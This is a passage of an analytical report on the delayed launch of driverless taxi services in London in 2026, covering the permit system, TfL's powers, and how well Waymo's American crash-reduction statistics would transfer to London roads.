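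The mayor said TfL would judge applications for its consent by whether they supported his transport strategy, TaxiPoint reported. The strategy aims to eliminate deaths and serious injuries on the roads, cut traffic by 10–15%, and have people make 80% of trips on foot, by bicycle or by public transport, according to the London Assembly's *Autonomous Passenger Vehicles in London* (2026). TfL could therefore accept that Waymo's cars were safe and still refuse consent because they would add traffic.

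London does not issue the permits itself because the government wanted one national standard. The government followed a recommendation by the Law Commissions, independent bodies that review the law, which found that the existing licence categories did not suit cars with no driver. For example, Connick pointed out that a car club rents people a car to drive, while a private hire firm sends a car with a driver, but that this distinction no longer holds if a rented car can drive itself to the customer's destination.

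### How the target dates slipped

In June 2025, the government announced that it would allow small driverless taxi services in spring 2026, ahead of a possible wider rollout in 2027. According to Popa, Waymo planned to start a passenger pilot in London in April 2026 and a commercial service that September.

Waymo missed both dates. The software started driving around April, but without passengers, and companies could not apply for an APS permit until May. When the Assembly began its investigation that month, it described operators as aiming to launch commercial services by the end of the year.

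In mid-September, no operator in London had permission to sell driverless rides. Later that month, Waymo confirmed that it would seek an APS permit but gave no launch date, according to FutureSearch. Wright reported on 15 October that Waymo, Wayve with Uber, and Freenow with the Chinese company Baidu had still not formally applied to the DVSA.

The trade association techUK had given a different impression in July, when it wrote that pilot applications were "now under consideration". It may have been referring to informal discussions before an application. On 6 November, the DVSA declined to confirm whether it held an application from Waymo, according to FutureSearch.

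On 25 November, Waymo's British web page still read "We are not yet offering commercial rides". The same day, two weeks after Waymo paused its American freeway trips, a transport minister told Parliament that the authorities would not simply accept companies' safety assurances.

By early December, a launch in 2026 had become very unlikely. TfL has six weeks to respond once the DVSA asks for its consent. If the DVSA had asked on 5 December and TfL had taken the full six weeks, the answer would have come on 16 January 2027. FutureSearch forecasts that the first paid driverless ride will take place in mid-2027 at the earliest, and most plausibly in early 2028.

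### Who is responsible for the delay?

Industry has mostly attributed the delay to Transport for London (TfL). In July, techUK wrote that self-driving services would arrive in London that year, pending TfL's approval. Anonymous sources told the Financial Times that TfL had held companies up by failing to publish guidelines on how it would decide, according to *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year* (Kersley, 2026).

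In April, TfL warned that no current autonomous vehicle met its licensing standards for carrying paying passengers, according to *Khan and Alexander face standoff over Robotaxi approval in London* (Stonham, 2026). In July, its director of strategy, Christina Calderato, said she did not think TfL was "in a rush to get the guidelines out".

But TfL cannot refuse a request it has not received, and the companies first need a vehicle listing from a national agency. According to FutureSearch, the government also clarified in October that the law does not require TfL to publish guidance before the DVSA decides on permits. The lack of guidance may still have caused delay, because a company might reasonably be reluctant to prepare an expensive application without knowing how TfL would judge it.

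Kersley spent two weeks interviewing researchers and people at TfL and the companies, and concluded that the causes went beyond the guidelines. He cited infighting at TfL, a power struggle involving the Green Party at City Hall and the limits of the technology.

The national government was enthusiastic about an early launch under Keir Starmer, but Andy Burnham's team seemed uneasy about the pace, according to Wright. In June, before Wright's report, Connick wrote that the government had no plans to change who issues permits but would keep the system under review.

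The Assembly committee wants the government to let TfL issue and withdraw permits and limit the size of fleets under the rules planned for 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026). It also recommended strict safety standards, closer work with the emergency services, and compulsory monitoring of the miles that cars drive empty. Khan has also asked for more powers.

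Besides asking for safeguards, the committee said it had not heard "sufficient evidence to persuade it that London should welcome autonomous passenger services", partly because it doubted that American safety figures would carry over. It also argued that London should start with its transport problems and then ask which of them the technology could solve. On 3 December, the London Assembly's *Research required on other uses for autonomous vehicle technology* (2026) called on the mayor and TfL to study a model based on public transport.

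Many Londoners share its doubts. In a YouGov survey for the committee, 42% opposed driverless passenger services and 29% supported them, according to the London Assembly. The most common concern, which 48% mentioned, was how the cars would respond to unexpected situations such as emergencies.

The dispute over powers may be slowing approval. The DVSA can vary, suspend or withdraw a permit, but TfL decides only once, when it consents or refuses. Calderato told the committee that "we have no further ongoing role once vehicles are out on the street". TfL may be able to negotiate limits on areas or numbers before it consents, but it is unclear whether it could enforce them.

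If TfL could withdraw its approval after three months of bad congestion, approving a small pilot would be a modest risk. Because it can't, it has more reason to wait for strong evidence before agreeing. More local power could therefore lead to an earlier launch. But operators might be reluctant to invest in depots and cars if a city could shrink their fleet at short notice.

### Why Uber and Wayve's cars carry drivers

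London's first commercial self-driving taxi service began on 3 September 2026, when Uber customers could first book rides in cars that use Wayve's software. The Associated Press article *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) includes a photo of a driver with his hands ready to intervene.

TfL licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, the ordinary legal category for minicabs, rather than the service using the new permits. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that a licensed driver must sit behind the wheel, be ready to intervene and take legal responsibility for the whole journey, even while the software is driving. The driver would therefore be required however well the software performed.

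The service is also very small. TfL approved up to 15 Ford Mustang Mach-E cars for a one-year trial, according to TaxiPoint's *TfL robocab trial gains cautious backing*. Kersley counted 12 cars at the launch, and the app they run on has 45,000 other licensed drivers in London. Russell, who chairs the London Assembly's Transport Committee, called the approval "not entirely unexpected" in *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026).

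Popa said the drivers were there for legal reasons, not technical ones. The law does require them, but that does not show that Wayve's software could manage without them. Wayve had not completed the vehicle listing either, and a company might choose the private hire route because it was unsure of its software or because it was tired of waiting for a permit.

The service shows that a company can carry paying passengers in London before it has a driverless permit, as long as it keeps a licensed driver in the car. Waymo has chosen to wait for the APS route, so its lack of paying passengers is partly a commercial choice and is weak evidence of whether its software drives better or worse than Wayve's.

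### Would the cars be ready if the law allowed it?

In Texas, Waymo could decide when to remove the specialist, so the date of its first rider-only drive there was a sign of how confident it was. The specialist's presence in London is not a sign of Waymo's confidence, because Waymo would have to keep one in its test cars whether it thought the software was ready in May or expected to need another two years.

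The lack of a formal application by mid-October is a little more informative, because the pilot scheme had been open for almost five months and a company with a complete safety case could have applied. But Waymo may have been waiting for TfL's guidance, or may not have wanted to apply to list left-hand-drive Jaguars if it planned to launch with a newer vehicle.

The London testing also can't directly prove that the cars are safe enough. If Waymo's 100 cars had each driven 20 miles a day under software control from mid-April to early December, they would have covered about 470,000 miles, or about 2.4 million at 100 miles a day. Britain has roughly one road death for every 200 million vehicle miles, so even a perfect record over either distance would give almost no direct evidence of the risk of a fatal crash.

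Regulators will therefore have to rely partly on more frequent events. They could ask Waymo for records of every takeover, long stop and encounter with an ambulance or police cordon. For each takeover, they could also ask for a simulation of what the software would have done next. They could also ask how reliably the cars detect different kinds of people. Siddartha Khastgir, the Warwick professor, told the committee at a hearing in June that representative training data was crucial for this, according to an AI-generated summary in Open Council Network's *Transport Committee* (2026).

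Waymo could produce most of this evidence without removing any specialists. For example, it could set up mock police cordons on a closed course, with tape, parked vans and officers giving hand signals, and publish how often the software stopped and stayed stopped. Neither the permit system nor TfL prevents this.

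## Does Waymo's American safety record apply to London?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles in America without a human driver. According to Waymo's safety page, they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance on the same kinds of street, and 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death. This is strong evidence that the system is safer than the average driver where it has driven. But both percentages compare Waymo with human drivers in particular American cities, and Londoners crash at a different rate and in different ways.

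Waymo acknowledges this limit on its London web page, where it describes the 82% as a comparison with a human driving "in the cities where we operate in the U.S."

### What the record covers

The comparison covers Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and 89% of the miles come from the first three. It leaves out Miami, San Antonio, Orlando, Nashville, San Diego, Tampa, Las Vegas and other newer markets, whose early months would be a better guide to London's. Atlanta is the newest area in the data, which Waymo (2026) added in June. There were about seven injury crashes in Atlanta over 8.6 million miles. With so few crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.7 per million miles, which is too wide a range to tell whether the system starts out worse in a new city.

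The 82% reduction in injury crashes is based on far more crashes than the 95% reduction in crashes involving serious injury or death. Waymo's cars were in about 183 injury crashes, where human drivers would have been in about 1,024. For crashes involving serious injury or death, Waymo's cars were in about three, where human drivers would have been in about 58. With only about three crashes, the standard calculation for rare events puts the true reduction anywhere between 85% and 99%.

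Waymo does not give a separate figure for deaths because it has not driven far enough for a reliable one. At the US rate of about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, we would expect only three or four deaths over the distance Waymo has covered, and chance could easily double or halve that number.

The comparison also excludes freeways, where Waymo's cars repeatedly entered closed lanes in 2026. It counts only crashes, so a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone does not affect the result.

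The injury figure was 82% in Waymo's updates at 170 million, 220 million and 271 million miles. Each update includes all the earlier miles, which smooths out changes, but more than a third of the current total was driven after the first of these updates. If that driving had been much worse, the percentage would have fallen.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The human benchmark is an estimate of how often people crash on comparable roads. Waymo calculates it from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways.

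It then counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo's rate is the second kind, because it is the number of Waymo cars that crash divided by the miles Waymo cars drive. American crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing Waymo's rate with human drivers' crashes per mile would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

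The next adjustment is for location. Robotaxis spend much of their time in busy districts, where people crash more often. Waymo divides each area into small cells and weights the human crash rate in each by its own driving:

*B* = Σ *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ

Here *r*ᵢ is the human crash rate in cell *i*, and *w*ᵢ is the share of Waymo's miles driven there. Suppose people crash twice per million miles in a quiet district and eight times in a busy one. If residents do 80% of their driving in the quiet district, their average is 3.2. If Waymo does 70% of its driving in the busy one, its benchmark is 6.2. The adjustment is reasonable, but it can change the result a lot.

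The last adjustment is for crashes that are not reported to the police. Waymo has to report even trivial contact to the American regulator, and in 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed the speed of the vehicles by less than 1 mph. Human drivers often don't report such collisions. The regulator estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo divides the human injury rate by 0.68, which raises it by about 47%. Without this correction, the human benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%.

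Airbag deployments are a useful check because Waymo makes no such correction for them and the counts depend less on whether someone calls the police. Waymo had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle. This measure also helps answer the objection that Waymo's cars sometimes have nobody inside to hurt, since their airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board.

People crash more often late at night, but Waymo can't adjust its human benchmark for the time of day because the mileage data are annual averages. None of the five areas gets much snow. The benchmark represents the average driver, and British law sets a higher standard.

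### What peer-reviewed studies found

Waymo's researchers have published this method in peer-reviewed journals. Their largest study, by Kusano and colleagues in 2025, covered 56.7 million rider-only miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, the study found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. The current results cover almost five times the distance and are similar. Reviewers checked the method and the older data, but not each later update.

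The insurer Swiss Re led a study with Waymo that used insurance claims instead of police records. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no bodily injury claims. A follow-up covered 25 million miles and added a comparison with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment than the average car. Compared with these newer cars, Waymo still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims, so the age of human-driven cars explains little of the difference.

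Waymo also publishes the crash identifiers, mileage and benchmark data so others can repeat the analysis. That makes the American result easier to trust than an unsupported company claim, though Waymo's own staff or partners produced the main studies.

### What would London's benchmark be?

Waymo (2023) argued that a fair comparison has to account for road types, traffic and pedestrian density, weather and hours of operation. By that standard, London needs its own benchmark. Waymo has not published one, but official British statistics are enough for a rough estimate.

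Police recorded roughly 23,000 injury crashes in Greater London in 2023, in which 95 people died and about 3,600 were seriously injured. Traffic covered about 20 billion vehicle miles, so there were about 1.15 injury crashes per million miles. At 1.8 vehicles per crash, that is about 2.1 crashed vehicles per million miles, and the American correction for under-reporting raises this to about 3. The same steps without the correction give about 0.3 per million miles for serious injuries and deaths.

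The table compares this estimate with Waymo's figures for injury crashes. All rates are crashed vehicles per million miles.

| Area | Rider-only miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
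| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All five | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| London | None reported | – | About 3 | – |

The London estimate could be too high or too low. Many London crashes involve one motor vehicle and a pedestrian or cyclist, so 1.8 vehicles per crash is probably too high. But the estimate covers all of Greater London, and Waymo's cars would probably drive mostly in busier areas with higher crash rates. British drivers may also report more or fewer of their crashes than Americans do. Serious-injury rates are even harder to compare, because British police count anyone admitted to hospital as seriously injured, while American police use a different scale.

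Deaths are easier to compare. London and Britain as a whole both have about 0.5 road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, less than half the American rate. London's human drivers therefore seem to have injury crashes about as often as human drivers in Waymo's American cities, but fewer of their crashes are fatal.

### Why the percentage might change

The reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, mostly because human crash rates differ between areas. The human benchmark varies by a factor of more than three across the five areas, while Waymo's own rate varies by a factor of less than two. Waymo crashes slightly more often per mile in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but its percentage reduction is much larger in San Francisco because the human benchmark there is so high.

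If Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in London, as it does in America, its rate would be 78% lower than a benchmark of 3 for the average London driver. If its rate doubled on unfamiliar roads, it would still be 55% lower. It would have to reach about 4.5 times the American rate to match the benchmark.

That margin is wide, but testing is still necessary. When researchers moved a model from Boston to Singapore, collisions became at least 10 times as common, although that model had trained on very little data. The margin is also smaller if Waymo is compared with good drivers. If careful and competent Londoners crash half as often as the average, Waymo's crash rate could rise only about 2.2 times before matching theirs.

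London also has a different mix of crashes. Crashes between vehicles at intersections account for about 39% of the American injury benchmark. Waymo had 96% fewer of them than the benchmark, which accounts for almost half of its total reduction. These crashes may contribute less in London, where speeds are lower and a smaller share of junctions are four-way. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists matter much more there, making up about 80% of the people killed or seriously injured on the city's roads.

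A different mix would not necessarily lower the overall reduction, which is

*R* = Σ *s*ᵢ*R*ᵢ

where *s*ᵢ is the share of human crashes of type *i*, and *R*ᵢ is Waymo's reduction for that type. In America, Waymo's reductions were 96% at intersections, 48% for one vehicle running into the back of another, 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. To take an invented mix, if each type made up a fifth of London's crashes, the overall reduction would be 81%, almost the same as in America.

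So it matters more whether the reduction for each type would hold in London. If the reductions for cyclists and motorcyclists both fell to 50%, the overall figure in this example would drop to 67%. Motorcyclists in London often ride between lanes of queuing traffic, which is illegal in most American states, though not in California. Waymo's record of avoiding motorcycles in Phoenix is therefore only partly relevant to a car turning through a queue in London.

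Lower speed limits could also reduce the safety benefit. Replacing human drivers with Waymo's system prevents the most injuries where people speed, drive drunk or look at their phones on fast roads. On a 20 mph street, the same mistakes are less likely to injure anyone, so there are fewer serious injuries to prevent per mile.

### The dispute over the American figures

The London Assembly Transport Committee wrote that it was "unconvinced" by the American data. It also said that Jeff Tumlin, the former head of San Francisco's transport agency, had questioned the operators' safety claims, and that the public wants more reassurance about driverless cars than about ordinary ones. According to Wolmar, Tumlin's evidence included many problems with emergency vehicles as well as congestion. Neither problem contradicts Waymo's crash statistics, which would not include a car that blocked an ambulance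 without touching anyone, even if that caused serious harm.

Wolmar calls the companies' safety claims "flimsy in the extreme" because they define safety as avoiding collisions. It would be fairer to call the claims narrow. Deaths and injuries in collisions are the main direct harm from road traffic, and the evidence about injuries is extensive. But London's authorities also have to consider delayed fire engines and blocked buses, which need separate measurements.

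The London Assembly's *How safe are Robocabs?* (2026) includes two other criticisms: that comparisons between human-driven and self-driving cars are misleading, and that self-driving cars have not driven far enough to assess their safety. For the second, the Assembly cites a Carnegie Mellon University publication from November 2022. That criticism was right at the time, since Waymo did not announce its first million rider-only miles until early 2023. Waymo's cars have now driven far enough to assess their safety on injuries, but not on deaths.

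Waymo responds to such doubts by saying that it has driven enough miles to rule out chance, that peer-reviewed papers describe its methods, and that the regulator can investigate if its crash reports are inconsistent. These points defend the American result well, but they do not address the committee's main doubt, because more miles in Phoenix, or a better review of them, cannot show how often the cars would crash in Hackney.

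James Gibson, executive director of the British organization Road Safety GB, cited Waymo's American safety figures in the company's announcement of its London service, but recommended a "progressive yet measured" introduction. In *Waymo cars coming to London*, posted to a mailing list about system safety, Ladkin (2025) judged Waymo's safety claim valid for the places where it had collected its data, but pointed out that San Francisco is not full of cyclists the way London is. Gibson's approach is compatible with Ladkin's doubt, since a small service could be used to test it.

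Waymo's relative safety also depends on which human drivers it is compared with. In July 2026, a report compared Waymo with New York's professional ride-hail drivers and concluded that Waymo was more dangerous. Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, traced a third of the statistical case to one crash in San Francisco, in which a Tesla travelling at 98 mph hit a line of cars at a red light. One of the cars it struck bumped into an empty Waymo waiting in the line. Counting such crashes is normal, because Waymo's own method also ignores fault, but there are too few to support a firm conclusion. London's licensed taxi drivers would still be a relevant comparison because Waymo would partly replace them, but Waymo says no suitable public data exist for taxi or ride-hail drivers in America.

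### Fewer crashes per mile, but perhaps more miles

A lower crash rate doesn't guarantee fewer crashes, because robotaxis can also add traffic. Streetsblog NYC (2026) argued that Waymo would improve a city's safety only if its rides replaced private car trips on a large scale, and pointed out that total driving in San Francisco had gone up.

Waymo's reply is that total driving would have to grow by more than 80% to cancel out the benefit, which it considers unrealistic. But that threshold does not follow from its crash rates. If a Waymo car has 18% as many injury crashes per mile as a human driver, and each Waymo mile replaces *f* miles of human driving, the change in crashes per Waymo mile, measured against the human rate, is

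0.18 − *f*

If every Waymo mile replaces a mile in a human-driven car (*f* = 1), crashes fall. If the passengers would otherwise have taken the Tube (*f* = 0), crashes rise slightly, even though total driving has grown by far less than 80%. The break-even point is *f* = 0.18, so crashes fall if more than 18% of Waymo miles replace human driving.

San Francisco may be well above that point. The London Assembly's *Call for evidence* (2026) cites unofficial estimates that Waymo provided about a quarter of the city's ride-hailing trips in 2025, and many of those passengers would probably have used Uber or Lyft instead. In London, more passengers might switch from buses and trains. Empty journeys between passengers also lower *f*, so the committee's proposal to monitor them is relevant to safety as well as congestion.

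### How many London miles would be enough?

The 3/*N* rule of thumb for the 95% upper limit comes from the chance of driving *N* miles without a crash, which is *e*^(−*λN*) at a rate of *λ* crashes per mile. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *λ* gives

*λ* = ln(20)/*N* ≈ 3/*N*

An ordinary driver would have an 86% chance of covering 50,000 miles without an injury crash, so a clean record over that distance would prove very little. It would rule out only rates above about 60 injury crashes per million miles, 20 times the rough London benchmark.

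The table shows how far Waymo would have to drive in London without a relevant crash to establish each result with 95% confidence, and how long that would take 100 cars each driving 100 miles a day.

| Result | Crash rate to rule out, per million miles | Miles needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer injury crashes than the average driver | 3 | 1 million | 100 days |
| Less than half as many injury crashes | 1.5 | 2 million | 200 days |
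| At least 82% fewer injury crashes | 0.54 | 5.6 million | 18 months |
| Fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths | 0.3 | 10 million | 2.7 years |
| Fewer deaths | 0.005 | 600 million | 164 years |

Waymo could therefore show within months that its cars have fewer injury crashes than the average London driver, but not that they cause fewer deaths.

A good system may still fail these tests by bad luck. If Waymo's true injury-crash rate in London were 0.67 per million miles, as in America, the chance of at least one injury crash in its first million miles would be about 49%. One crash raises the upper limit from 3/*N* to about 4.7/*N*, and two raise it to 6.3/*N*. After one crash, Waymo would therefore need almost 1.6 million miles to reach the same upper limit as one million miles without a crash.

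On 27 June 2026, a Waymo car and an oncoming motorbike collided on the Old Kent Road in London as the car left a queue to turn right, O'Malley (2026) reported in the newsletter *Odds and Ends of History*. A single collision can't show that the cars are dangerous, though some people online treated it as proof, and a few weeks without one couldn't show that they are safe. To count the collision properly, an analyst would need to know whether anyone was hurt, how far the fleet had driven, and whether the software or the specialist was in control.

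### What specialists' takeovers do to the count

With a specialist on board, the crash count leaves out crashes that the specialist prevented. If specialists prevent a fraction *q* of the crashes that the software would otherwise have, the software's own rate is

*λ*(software) = *λ*(observed) / (1 − *q*)

A million miles without an injury crash would show that the injury crash rate with specialists is probably below 3 per million miles. But if specialists prevent 90% of these crashes, the software alone could still have up to 30 per million miles, 10 times the London benchmark. Nobody outside Waymo knows what share of crashes the specialists prevent.

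Analysts can get a better estimate by simulating what would have happened without each takeover. Suppose specialists took over 200 times in a million miles. The simulations show that the software would have driven safely in 190 cases and had a 30% chance of an injury crash in each of the other 10. The expected number of prevented crashes is 10 × 0.3, or three. Adding these to a record with no actual crashes gives a rate of about 3 per million miles, no better than the average driver.

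The estimate depends heavily on how the simulated road users behave. If they brake harder than real Londoners would, the true figure might be 60% rather than 30%, which would double the estimate. Specialists can also cause crashes that the software might have avoided, for instance by braking suddenly in front of a bus.

### What Waymo requires before rider-only driving

Waymo uses more than crash statistics to decide when a specialist can leave the car. It has published the acceptance criteria it uses before deployment, and describes its crash record as a check afterwards. Each new version of the software and equipment has to meet criteria for the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and the company's operations. A separate safety case examines whether this process is sound. The goal is an "absence of unreasonable risk", which differs from beating a human average because a system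 could have few crashes overall and still have one unacceptable fault.

Evidence about the architecture, such as whether the car can stop safely after its main computer fails, should mostly carry over from America because the London cars use the same equipment. Waymo would need new British evidence about operations, including how remote staff apply the Highway Code and how firefighters get a stopped car moved.

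Waymo's tests of driving behaviour apply only partly to London. Some check whether the software avoids collisions in sudden conflicts at least as well as NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"), a model of a driver who is sober and already looking at the danger. This is a tougher comparison than the average driver, and probably closer to the British legal standard. Engineers can reuse a test in which a child runs into the road, but they would need to add others, such as one in which a motorcyclist overtakes a queue of traffic as the car turns right through it.

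Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This method does not require the 600 million miles, because it starts with crashes already known to be fatal.

Engineers could run the same test on London's fatal collisions, which killed about 95 people in 2023 alone. British police investigate such collisions in detail, often recording skid marks, speeds and sight lines. Engineers could use these records to reconstruct several years of collisions, including those that killed pedestrians and cyclists, and publish how many the software avoided. This would test the software on the crashes that kill Londoners, which the American record cannot do. It would not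 produce a death rate, because some victims would have behaved differently towards a different car.
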